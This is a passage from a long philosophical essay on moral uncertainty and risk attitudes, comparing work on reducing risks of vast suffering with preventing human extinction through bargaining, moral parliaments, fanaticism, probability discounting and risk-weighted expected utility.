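Doubling every score on one theory multiplies all the products by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. Felix therefore doesn't need a common scale.

Both representatives reject the star system, so they bargain over the other two projects. Suppose without a deal each gets the project it likes less. If λ is the chance that Felix funds the extinction project, the classical representative's gain is proportional to λ and the other's to 1 − λ. With equal credences, the product of their gains is largest when λ is one half, so Felix should toss a coin. If his money does good in proportion to the amount he spends, he could also give half to each project.

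The result depends on the choice of disagreement point. If Felix would fund nothing without a deal, the extinction project's chance falls to about 39 per cent, because the suffering-only representative prefers no project to that one and so has a stronger bargaining position. Nobody knows what would "really" happen if moral theories failed to agree, so the choice of disagreement point remains open.

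Bargaining favours compromises. Suppose a fourth project would help prevent major wars, lower both risks, and give each representative 70 per cent of the gain from its favourite project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining selects such a compromise over any other option or lottery whenever the credence in each theory is between 30 and 70 per cent. On the common scale, Felix would still choose the extinction project, which scores 0.0037, compared with 0.0027 for the compromise.

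They point out that bargaining doesn't distinguish between dividing a budget and tossing a coin for all of it, and they doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be equally happy with the coin. Bargaining can also be fanatical if the disagreement point is far worse for the likelier theory's representative and only slightly worse for the less likely theory's. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the question open.

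Some other proposals divide Felix's resources at the start. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines agents for each theory who receive a share in proportion to credence and can then bargain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also gives each theory a share. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If Felix's credences are equal, half of his money goes to reducing the risk of vast suffering and half to reducing the risk of extinction.

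### A moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which delegates represent each theory. Felix's parliament has 100 members, 50 for each theory. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. Each then casts one vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a project with 60 votes has a 60 per cent chance.

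This rule gives a majority a reason to bargain with a minority, since the majority could lose the decision even if only a few delegates vote against it. But it could also lead Felix to do something that hardly any delegate supports. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord let the delegates *believe* that a lottery will decide, and then pick the option with the most votes. Real members of parliament would notice the trick, but Felix can stipulate that his delegates don't.

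With only the original three projects, 50 delegates vote to cut the risk of vast suffering, 50 vote to cut the risk of extinction and nobody votes for the star system, so the vote is tied.

The project on war changes this. Each group has a one-half chance of getting its favourite, and the compromise offers it 70 per cent of the same gain for certain, so all 100 delegates should vote for the compromise. If Felix had 80 per cent credence in classical utilitarianism, the classical utilitarian delegates would expect 80 per cent of their gain from the lottery and would refuse the compromise. The extinction project would then win by 80 votes to 20.

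A parliament's decisions can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the delegates form three equally large groups. The first prefers A to B and B to C, the second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the decision depends on which pair they vote on. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect, and think that some such defect is almost unavoidable for any method that isn't fanatical.

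### The exchange about common scales

Felix's example helps explain the forum dispute about the first claim, that even people who count only suffering should almost completely ignore rare headaches compared with universal torture. One participant objected that the claim seemed to assume a common scale. That assumption would be restrictive and could lead to fanaticism if a person gave any credence to a lexical view. Someone who gave equal weight to classical and negative utilitarianism, and used any method other than a common scale, might plausibly conclude that s-risks matter more than existential risks.

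The participant who had made the claim denied using a common scale. Under variance normalisation, bargaining or any other method in which no single theory determines every decision, someone who cares only about suffering would not use their influence to prevent the headaches instead of the torture. The objector then admitted misreading the claim as a comparison between suffering and lost happiness.

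The reply is right about Felix's methods, as long as the headaches and the torture compete for the same resources. In Clara's earlier calculation, lowering the probability of torture by one in a trillion was worth about 220,000 times as much as abolishing the headaches. Multiplying all her scores by a positive number, as Felix does when he equalises variances, doesn't change that ratio. Her representative in a bargain would readily give up the headache project to reduce the risk of torture, and so would her delegates in a parliament.

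If only the headaches are at stake, however, some of these methods can give them a lot of influence. Suppose Felix has to choose between curing the headaches and building concert halls across the utopia. If he equalises variances for this decision alone, the suffering-only view has as much influence as it would in a decision about universal torture. To keep the headaches' influence proportionate to their severity, he has to consider his decisions together.

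The objector is also right that the choice of method matters when suffering is weighed against lost happiness. With the same credences, Felix should reduce the risk of extinction if he uses a common scale, reduce the risk of vast suffering if he equalises variances, and toss a coin if he uses bargaining.

### Should potential yield on small losses?

The second claim is that we should give up some of civilisation's potential for the sake of other moral concerns when the proportional loss is tiny. Suppose Felix has 90 per cent credence in the total view, on which each extra star system of happy people adds the same value however many are already full. He has 10 per cent credence in a duty theory, on which keeping promises matters more than creating happy lives. Suppose also that civilisation has promised to leave one star system in 10^20 empty.

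If ten billion people could live happily in that system for a billion years, settling it would create 10^19 years of happy life. With the theories on a common scale, Felix should keep the promise only if it is worth more than 9 × 10^19 such years on the duty theory, and few people value a promise that highly. Value is linear on the total view, so settling this system counts for just as much even though the other 10^20 systems are full.

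Felix gets a different answer if he scales each theory so that everything that matters on it adds up to 1. The full utopia then counts as 1 on the total view. Suppose this promise counts as 0.01 on the duty theory. Settling the system is worth 0.9 × 10^-20, and keeping the promise is worth 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, about 10^17 times as much. On this scaling, Felix should keep the promise unless his credence in the duty theory is below about 10^-18.

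This result depends on scaling across all the decisions Felix could ever face. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively recommend equalising variances only among the available options, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. If Felix does that, settling scores 1 on the total view and −1 on the duty theory, and not settling scores the reverse. He has 90 per cent credence in the total view, so he breaks the promise. The participant who made the second claim also named variance normalisation as a method that doesn't need a common scale, but it supports yielding here only if it covers all possible decisions.

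The result of bargaining also depends on whether choices are considered separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is torn between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on preventing extinction. On total utilitarianism, killing is slightly better and the extinction work is much better. On common-sense morality, killing is much worse and helping homeless people is slightly better. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should refuse to kill and give the money to the extinction work, so that each choice follows the theory on which it has higher stakes.

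Felix could make a deal of the same kind. The total view's representative would gladly give up one star system in 10^20 for help with preventing extinction. But if the duty theory's representative already wants to prevent extinction, it has no such help to offer. The result then depends on the disagreement point, which is what Felix would do without a deal. If he would do nothing about extinction, both representatives have a lot to gain from a deal, and he should keep the promise. If he would work on extinction anyway, only the star system remains in dispute, and he should settle that system with a probability of 90 per cent.

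The case for yielding is therefore strongest when the other concern shares no obvious unit with happiness. Pain is easier to compare with happiness, because classical utilitarianism counts both. Suppose Felix returns to equal credences in classical utilitarianism and the suffering-only view, and could spare a million people a century of pain by leaving the system empty. At an exchange rate of 2, that relief is worth 2 × 10^8 years of happy life, and the star system is worth 50 billion times as much. Someone who thinks the two theories agree about suffering has a good reason to use this scale, and must then either settle the system or give some weight to a concern besides total welfare.

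### Do small concessions add up?

A civilisation of 10^20 star systems might face the same conflict many times. If one system in every hundred were under a solemn promise, keeping all the promises would leave 10^18 systems empty and lose 1 per cent of civilisation's potential. For a classical utilitarian with Emma's probabilities, that loss is worth 0.003 of the utopia, or 30 times the good done by Felix's project on vast suffering.

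A rule that ignores any loss below one part in a billion would be dangerous, because a billion losses of that size would add up to the whole. Felix should give each star system its small weight instead of rounding it down to zero, since on the total view the last concession loses as much value as the first.

Each promise also counts for less. If everything that matters on the duty theory is worth 1 in total, 10^18 promises can't each be worth a hundredth. Suppose the promises are equally important and nothing else matters on that theory. At Felix's 10 per cent credence in the theory, keeping them all is worth 0.1 and the lost potential is worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so he should still keep them. If his credence were 1 per cent, the figures would be 0.01 and 0.0099, and he would be almost indifferent.

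On this scale, a theory with credence q can justify losing up to q/(1 − q) of civilisation's potential in total, if that loss secures everything that matters according to the theory. Dividing resources in proportion to credence gives a similar result. The representative of a theory with 1 per cent credence would receive 1 per cent of the star systems, or 10^18, and could leave them all empty.

Felix can't keep within such a limit by judging each concession on its own. Newberry and Ord warn that a parliament that votes on each issue separately can end up with a series of decisions that every delegate would reject in favour of another series. They admit that a single vote on everything is too complicated to hold. Felix could instead decide in advance how much to concede overall and keep a running total, giving priority to the promises that matter most.

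## Does the argument rest on tiny probabilities?

On Clara's figures, universal torture accounts for most of the suffering she expects as long as its probability is above about 1 in 2.2 × 10^17. Many people agree that such a future would be terrible but don't want so remote a possibility to determine how they spend their money. They suspect that anyone could justify almost anything by imagining a large enough harm.

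The suspicion is about probability fanaticism. Kosonen defines this in *Tiny probabilities of great value* as the thesis that, for any finite amount of value and any probability above zero, there is a larger amount such that getting the larger amount with that probability is better than getting the smaller amount for certain. The matching thesis about losses, which Russell (2021) calls negative fanaticism in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, matters more for s-risks. On this thesis, for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is a greater finite loss such that suffering the smaller loss for certain is better than risking the greater loss with that probability.

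Anyone who maximises expected value, and thinks outcomes can be good or bad without limit, accepts both theses. A loss with probability p outweighs a sure loss of x if it is larger than x/p. But someone can accept one thesis without the other. Clara, for example, accepts only the negative thesis, because she thinks suffering can always get worse but nothing is better than a world without it.

People can reject fanaticism and still take unlikely disasters seriously. Russell describes Kayla, who has a slight cough. It is very probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party because she might have COVID-19 and infect her grandfather. If a vast-suffering future has a probability of 1 in 1,000, Clara can give it great weight for the same sort of reason. At 1 in 10^17, the torture would still make up over two thirds of her expected suffering, but only because she takes such a tiny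 probability at face value, which would be fanatical. The original claim about headaches and torture does not cover this case, because it applies only when both possibilities have non-negligible credence.

### From a certain harm to a remote one

A 99.9 per cent chance that ten thousand people will be tortured seems worse than the certainty that a thousand will be. If we again multiply the probability by 0.999 and the number of victims by ten, the prospect seems worse still. After about 39,000 such steps, the probability is 1 in 10^17 and the number of victims has more than 39,000 digits. If each prospect is worse than the one before, and "worse than" is transitive, this remote chance is worse than the certain torture of a thousand people.

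*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives this continuum argument in terms of lives saved, starting with one life saved for certain and moving to 10^10 lives with a probability of 0.999999. In a version that Kosonen retells, the devil repeatedly offers a dying person ten times as many happy years in exchange for a 0.1 per cent lower chance of getting them. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 trades she has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving. Stopping after ten trades would have given her ten billion years with a probability of about 99 per cent.

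People who accept transitivity but want to avoid fanaticism have to say that, at some point, no increase in the stakes can make up for a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson grants that this may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, but argues that it makes decisions absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. If the threshold were one in a million, a risk of universal torture just below it would matter less than a risk of a single headache just above it.

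*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) answers that the line between negligible and non-negligible probabilities can be vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a few grains are not a heap. In the same way, slightly lowering a probability may never seem to make it negligible, though 1 in 10 clearly isn't negligible and 1 in 10^100 clearly is. Some vagueness seems to Barrett more acceptable than fanaticism.

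### An argument from distant planets

Another argument extends separability, one of Mogensen's premises, to uncertain prospects. The extended premise implies that suffering we can't affect should not change our choices. The table adapts one of Barrett's examples to harms. Each entry is a number of victims, and the five states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
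|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure harm and distant planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Risk and distant planet | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Once we include the distant planet, both options have a one in five chance of each total from 1 to 4 victims. The remaining one in five chance is of 5 victims with the sure harm and 1,000 with the risk. The sure harm is therefore better by stochastic dominance: for any number of victims, it is at least as likely as the risk to keep the total at or below that number, and for some numbers it is more likely. By separability, the sure harm must also be better when the distant planet is left out.

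With a longer table, the same reasoning favours a sure harm to one person over a 1 in 10^17 risk whenever that risk threatens more than 10^17 people. Clara's arithmetic gives the same result, but this argument does not assume that anyone should maximise expected value.

Russell shows that the argument's two principles conflict in some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, 2^n happy lives result. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible result is one life lower, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. Russell then links the lotteries with an extra coin. If it lands heads, X produces one life and Y produces twice W's result minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. Together,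 X and Y therefore always produce the same number of lives as the two copies of W.

Defenders of fanaticism can restrict separability to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, or to distant events that are statistically independent of our choices. Barrett thinks these restrictions miss the original reason for separability. If what happens in a distant galaxy shouldn't affect our choices, it shouldn't matter how many outcomes are possible there. Russell isn't persuaded by the arguments for fanaticism but doesn't claim to know whether it is false.

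### What fanaticism costs

Fanaticism could take Clara's attention away from the vast-suffering future. Barrett points out that fanaticism, together with a few widely accepted assumptions, implies that any chance of infinite value is better than a guarantee of any finite value. If the same holds for losses, a fanatical Clara should worry mainly about tiny risks of infinite suffering and much less about the torture of 10^30 people.

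Fanatics can also lose money predictably. Suppose lottery W pays in dollars. A fanatic who cares only about money thinks W is better than any finite prize, even though all its prizes are finite. Kosonen imagines that this fanatic holds a slightly better version of W and knows that, once she sees her winnings, she will pay $100 to exchange them for W. To stop herself, she pays $50 in advance to keep the better lottery. She could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer.

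Wilkinson replies to the intuition against fanaticism with evidence that people judge small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason to distrust a quick dismissal of a 1 in 1,000 chance, but a weaker reason to accept arguments that rest on a 1 in 10^17 chance, since Barrett reports that his own objection to fanaticism grows stronger on reflection.

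### Limiting value or ignoring small probabilities

One alternative is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If the value of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, changing the probability of one by 1 in 10^17 can't change the expected value by more than 2 × 10^-17. Barrett objects that each additional life of suffering is just as bad as the last.

A limit could instead apply to how much weight outcomes get in decisions, but this has strange effects too. Barrett imagines someone who is almost certain that ten billion people exist but assigns a probability of 10^-18 to being alone in the universe. If ten billion lives are close enough to the limit, she should prefer adding one life if she is alone over adding 10^60 lives if she is not. With a similar limit on bad outcomes, someone who believed that the universe already contained enormous suffering would have little reason to prevent more.

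Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrett lists thresholds suggested by Buffon in 1777, Condorcet in 1785 and the philosopher Bradley Monton in 2019. The choice of threshold can determine whether we ignore the possibility of a future with vast suffering.

| Threshold | Probability 1 in 1,000 | Probability 1 in a million | Probability 1 in 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
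| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Monton: 1 in 2 × 10^15 | Counts | Counts | Ignored |

Applying this rule to each outcome separately could make us ignore a serious danger. Universal torture could come about in 10^20 slightly different ways, each with a negligible probability, even if their combined probability is not negligible. *Tail discounting* avoids this problem by ranking an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring both ends, up to the threshold probability. How finely we divide the outcomes in between doesn't matter.

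### Small probabilities and small changes

A danger can be fairly likely even if one person can hardly affect it. Suppose Grace, a donor with Clara's values, thinks universal torture has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Like Clara earlier, she can either lower that probability by one in a trillion or abolish the headaches for certain. By Clara's arithmetic, reducing the risk of torture is much the better choice.

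Tail discounting barely changes this. With Buffon's threshold, Grace sets aside the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of 1 in 10,000, which leaves nine tenths of the torture's probability in her calculation. Her donation still reduces that remainder by one trillionth, so it keeps almost all its value. But if the torture had a probability of 1 in 20,000, she would set all of it aside, and even preventing it altogether would matter only as a tie-breaker.

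*Difference-making discounting* instead ignores small probabilities of making a large difference. Grace's donation has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the torture, however likely the torture is. Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would rule out the donation, so she should cure the headaches, but Monton's threshold would not rule it out. Barrett leans towards this kind of discounting because it best matches his sense that people shouldn't give up a sure benefit for something that will almost certainly achieve nothing.

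In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) thinks nearly all practical cases involve small changes to probabilities that aren't themselves small. A voter's favourite candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning, and one vote raises it slightly. Existential risk is similar, since humanity is neither certain to survive nor certain to perish. Tarsney argues that we should ultimately care about how things turn out, not about the difference we make ourselves. Someone who objects to acting on a one in a trillion chance will probably also object to acting to change a probability by one in a trillion, so a rule that discounts only tiny probabilities doesn't fully answer the objection.

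Difference-making discounting affects much more than s-risks, because a donation towards preventing extinction or settling another star system also has only a tiny chance of changing the far future. If Grace ignores such chances, she should usually favour people she can help now, and she has no reason to protect civilisation's potential instead of preventing torture.

Discounting tiny probabilities affects Emma's trade-offs when the loss is very small, but not when it is as large as 1 per cent of potential. At k = 1, she gives up one star system in 10^20 for any cut in the risk of vast suffering above 3 × 10^-21. If Monton's threshold is applied to changes in probability, she needs a cut of at least 5 × 10^-16. To match a 1 per cent loss of potential, she needs a cut of 0.003 even without discounting. That is above all of the thresholds, so discounting doesn't change the trade-off.

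### When small changes add up

If a billion donors could each lower the probability of torture by one in a trillion, together they could eliminate a risk of one in 1,000. But if each donor ignores changes that small, none of them will act and the risk will remain.

Tarsney develops a similar point into a general argument against anti-fanaticism, the view that rationality requires us to prefer some sure benefits to any small enough change in probability, however much is at stake. The table illustrates the argument by showing the number of torture victims in each of three equally likely states. Each swap is certain to spare one person but adds four victims in one of the states.

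| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After the first swap | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| After the second swap | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| After the third swap | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The same pattern arises with any threshold, however small, and not only with one in three. Suppose Grace always ignores a one-in-a-trillion chance of more victims when she can certainly spare someone from torture. There are a trillion equally likely states, and each swap spares one person in every state but adds a trillion and one victims in one state, a different one each time. Grace accepts every swap, and after a trillion of them there is certainly one more victim than at the start. She must therefore prefer the first position to the last, even though she preferred each new position to the one before it.

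To avoid this circle, Grace could deny that an outcome with fewer victims is better than one with more when both are certain, or deny that for every outcome there is a worse one. Neither option is attractive. She could also accept the circle. Tarsney admits that it may be too long for anyone to exploit in practice, but he still considers circular preferences a serious drawback.

Limits on value and tail discounting don't lead to such circles, because they don't always dismiss small changes. For example, someone who puts a limit on value and expects an excellent future may prefer a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain. The saved life would probably add almost nothing to a world already near the limit.

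Tarsney favours a middle position, on which reason doesn't require Grace to rank every pair of options. She may accept many of the swaps without ranking them in advance, as long as she refuses the last one if accepting it would be inconsistent with her earlier choices. This offers her little guidance, because she could rationally either fund the work on torture or cure the headaches.

Barrett acknowledges that difference-making discounting can lead people to pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they began. He replies that fanatics face worse problems of the same kind, because someone could charge them any finite amount for a fresh game of W. This reply supports his view over fanaticism, but Tarsney's middle position avoids the circular trades without requiring fanaticism.

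### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. In a modern variation, a stranger asks Pascal for 100 dollars and promises to bring back an infinite sum tomorrow. Expected value seems to favour paying as long as there is any chance that the stranger is honest. A sceptic might see s-risks the same way, as a story that relies on enormous stakes to make up for a lack of evidence.

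The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that s-risks are not that improbable, because they could come about in many ways and some of the causes are familiar. People have inflicted suffering deliberately, as tyrants do, and through indifference, as in factory farming, and a great deal of suffering occurs in nature. New technology can also enable harms that earlier generations could not have imagined, as nuclear weapons did.

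This evidence makes a probability of 1 in 10^17 hard to defend for suffering on a larger scale than Earth has seen. It is less informative about a vast-suffering future, for which a credence of one in a billion is easier to defend.

Max Daniel's 2017 comparison between s-risks and extinction caused by AI supports another reply. If the two are similarly likely, someone who works to prevent extinction can't dismiss s-risks as a Pascalian wager. But this won't persuade anyone who finds both risks too speculative.

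Neither reply defends acting on tiny probabilities, since both deny that the probability is tiny. They also leave Grace's difficulty untouched.

### When there is no expected value

The calculations so far have involved small probabilities, but they have all produced an expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that the expected value of the future may be undefined.

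His first illustration is the Pasadena game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes n flips, the result is worth 2^n/n. It is good if n is odd and bad if n is even. The probability of needing n flips is 1/2^n, so the outcomes contribute

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

to the expected value. In this order, the total approaches about 0.69. If we instead take two good outcomes for every bad one, it approaches about 1.04, and with a suitable order we can get any total we like. The good outcomes alone add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, and nothing about the game makes one order correct.

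The same thing happens with the Cauchy distribution, a smooth curve on which the probability density of a value v is

p(v) = 1 / (π(1 + v²)).

The curve has no defined average, even though it is symmetric around zero. Its tails shrink so slowly that the positive half contributes infinity to the average and the negative half minus infinity, and the sum of the two is undefined.

Wilkinson thinks the far future could resemble these cases. He imagines life spreading to many clusters, each of which may die out or found new ones. As the universe expands, the clusters move too far apart to affect one another, so a disaster in one can't destroy the rest. The average life might be good or bad. In a simplified version of this model, the probability that the future's value exceeds a large amount x falls in proportion to 1/√x, and the same holds for its badness. Making x 100 times as large therefore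 makes the probability only ten times smaller, so larger futures contribute more and more to the expectation.

Emma's exchange rate doesn't help her here, because multiplying infinite expected suffering by k leaves it infinite, and she still has to subtract it from infinite expected happiness. Neither utopia nor hell dominates, whatever k is. Clara has only the bad tail to consider, so her expected suffering is infinite whatever she does. By expected value alone, neither of them can even say that saving a child's life today improves the world's prospects.

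The expected value would be defined if civilisation were limited to 10^20 star systems for a limited time, because its value would then have a maximum and a minimum. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that such limits exist. Any non-zero probability of a future like the one in his model leaves the overall expected value undefined. The argument therefore depends on counting probabilities however small, and tail discounting would block it by cutting off both tails. Giving extra value less and less weight in very good and very bad outcomes can also produce a defined answer.

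Wilkinson instead wants to keep expected value where it works and extend it to the problem cases. He argues that many published extensions can't rank the options we actually face, but that a strong enough one can. It should, for instance, rank saving a life above doing nothing, and favour preventing extinction if the future leans towards good outcomes but oppose it if the future leans towards bad ones.

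The result can depend heavily on the details of the repair. In a much simpler one than his, Emma ignores all futures beyond some size, compares her options, and then lets the limit grow. Suppose k is 100. If she cuts off good and bad futures at the same *value*, survival is better than extinction when good futures are more than 10 times as likely as equally large bad ones. If she cuts them off at the same *population*, good futures must be more than 100 times as likely. With either cut-off, even the slightest improvement in the odds of good futures over bad ones eventually outweighs any finite benefit she could provide today.

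## Should the worst outcomes get extra weight?

Emma can make the vast-suffering future count for more by raising her exchange rate. Hannah doesn't want to do that, because she thinks a unit of suffering matters exactly as much as a unit of happiness. But when she doesn't know how things will turn out, she cares more about avoiding the worst result than about getting the best one, so she turns down some gambles with positive expected value.

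The philosopher Lara Buchak built on work by John Quiggin to develop a decision theory that permits this caution. In her theory, an option's value is its *risk-weighted expected utility*, where "utility" means the value of an outcome. The weighting changes how much each outcome counts in the sum, but not the outcome's value.

### How the weighting works

Suppose the future has a 10 per cent chance of vast suffering, worth −1, a 40 per cent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 50 per cent chance of utopia, worth 1. Its expected value is 0.4. Hannah can also reach that figure by starting from the worst outcome and adding the chances of doing better. She is sure of getting at least −1. She has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one unit more than that, and a 50 per cent chance of getting a second unit on top:

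−1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.4.

Buchak's theory puts each of these probabilities through a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If the outcomes from worst to best are worth u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, an option's value is

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of at least uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. With r(p) = p², the future is worth −1 + 0.81 + 0.25 = 0.06. The table shows the resulting weight of each outcome.

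| Risk function | Vast suffering | Extinction | Utopia | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| p² | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| p³ | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.13 | −0.15 |

In the last row, Hannah prefers certain extinction to an uncertain future, even though utopia is five times as likely as vast suffering and exactly as good as vast suffering is bad. Her preference changes at an exponent of about 2.25.

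That is a lot of caution, but it may not be unreasonable. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) reports a rough limit that Buchak suggests. A reasonable person might care five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, but not much more. That makes r(0.5) one sixth, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. So p³ exceeds the limit, but a lower exponent is enough for Hannah to prefer extinction.

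It doesn't follow that Hannah should make extinction slightly more likely. Suppose her risk function is p³. If humanity were certain to survive, with the same odds of five to one in favour of utopia, the future would be worth 0.16, which is better than extinction. The actual future, with its 40 per cent chance of extinction, is worse than either certain survival or certain extinction. If Hannah raised the probability of extinction to 41 per cent and lowered the probabilities of the other two outcomes in proportion, the value would fall a little further. She would gain only by raising it above about 62 per cent.

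Someone might think that Hannah gets less out of each extra unit of a good thing. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally but still picks a nature reserve with a certain 49 new species over one with an even chance of 100 or none. A reader commenting on *Longtermism, risk, and extinction*, a version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspected that Sheila doesn't really value 100 species more than twice as much as 49.

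Pettigrew replied that this explanation fails for a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. If getting nothing is worth zero, the first choice means that 0.11 times the value of one million exceeds 0.10 times the value of five million, and the second means the reverse. No values for the prizes can explain both choices, but a risk function can. Another commenter preferred to keep expected value and count the regret of losing a sure million as part of the outcome.

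Hannah's caution also differs from a high exchange rate, because she gives extra weight to bad outcomes but not to the people who suffer within an outcome that is good on the whole. If Gloor's flawed paradise, where 1 per cent of lives are constant misery, were certain to come about, Hannah would value it at 0.98, as a classical utilitarian does, whereas Emma would call it terrible if her k were 1,000.

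### Small losses again

With r(p) = p², Hannah gains 0.91² − 0.9² = 0.0181 by moving one percentage point of probability from vast suffering to extinction. Losing a share e of the utopia lowers the value for her by 0.25e.

| Risk function | Gain from the percentage point | Cost of losing a share e of utopia | Loss that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.5e | 2 per cent |
| p² | 0.0181 | 0.25e | 7.2 per cent |
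| p³ | 0.0246 | 0.125e | 20 per cent |

With p², vast suffering therefore takes priority over small losses about 3.6 times as strongly as it does in plain expected value, partly because suffering gets more weight and partly because utopia gets less. When both futures are unlikely, the reduction for utopia is much larger than the increase for suffering. If the worst outcome has a small probability s, p² gives it a weight of 1 − (1 − s)², which is never more than 2s, or twice its weight in plain expected value. But a utopia with a probability of one in 100,000 gets only a 100,000th of the weight it had before.

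Caution can reverse one of Emma's decisions. With a 30 per cent chance of utopia and a one in 1,000 chance of vast suffering, a classical utilitarian did better to recover 1 per cent of the utopia than to eliminate the risk. With p², the recovery is worth 0.0009 and eliminating the risk is worth 0.002, so Hannah should eliminate the risk, even without giving suffering a higher exchange rate. When the loss is a single star system in 10^20, caution makes no practical difference, because the risk of vast suffering already outweighed that loss by a huge margin.

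It also makes little difference to Clara's choice between rare headaches and universal torture. Using p² could at most roughly double the weight of the torture, which was already about 10^17 times worse.

### A model in which extinction wins

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to humanity's survival. He measures value in years of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and he distinguishes four futures. In the long happy future, humanity lasts a billion years, with ten billion people living wonderfully at any time. In the long miserable one, the same number suffer without relief, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The other two, which rank between these, are extinction within a century and a broad category of futures that are either mediocre or happy but short. The weights in the last column follow from his figures.

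| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99 per cent | 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 per cent | 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10^-7 |

A donor can do nothing, give to a "Happy Future Fund" or give to a "Quiet End Foundation", which works towards a painless end to humanity. A donation to the fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and a donation to the foundation raises it by the same amount. Pettigrew writes one in 10,000, but he uses the smaller figure in his calculation. The probabilities of the other three outcomes change in proportion.

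The fund adds about a billion years of wonderful life in expectation. But with an exponent of 1.5, the long happy future loses over 99 per cent of its weight, while the weight of the long miserable one rises by half. The happy future then has only about a fifth of the miserable one's weight, although it is 100 times as likely. Giving to the fund becomes as bad as losing about nine million years of wonderful life, and Pettigrew concludes that a donor this cautious should support the Quiet End Foundation. Unlike in Hannah's example, even a small increase in the probability of extinction counts as an improvement here, because utopia is so unlikely.

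An exponent of 1.5 is modest. Someone with that risk function would still prefer a 50% chance of 100 new species to a guaranteed 35, but not to a guaranteed 36.

Pettigrew tests the result by changing his assumptions. For exponents of 1.5 or more, the foundation is the better choice whatever the initial probability of extinction. If art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, the fund becomes the better choice at an exponent of 1.5. At 1.6, the foundation is still better even if these achievements make that future eight times as valuable. The fund can also become the better choice by spending some of its money on improving the future if humanity survives, though a more cautious donor would support it only if the improvement were much larger.

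Lowering the probability of the long miserable future does more damage to Pettigrew's argument. One forum commenter thought the model made that future far too likely and asked what would happen if its probability were 1,000 to a million times lower. Pettigrew acknowledged that the result is reasonably sensitive to this, but said that with more risk aversion, extinction can win at lower probabilities. By his own figures, this works only over a narrow range. At one in 100 million, extinction wins only if the risk-aversion exponent is about 2 or higher. At one in a billion, the exponent would have to be over 200, because the mediocre future alone is then reason enough to survive.

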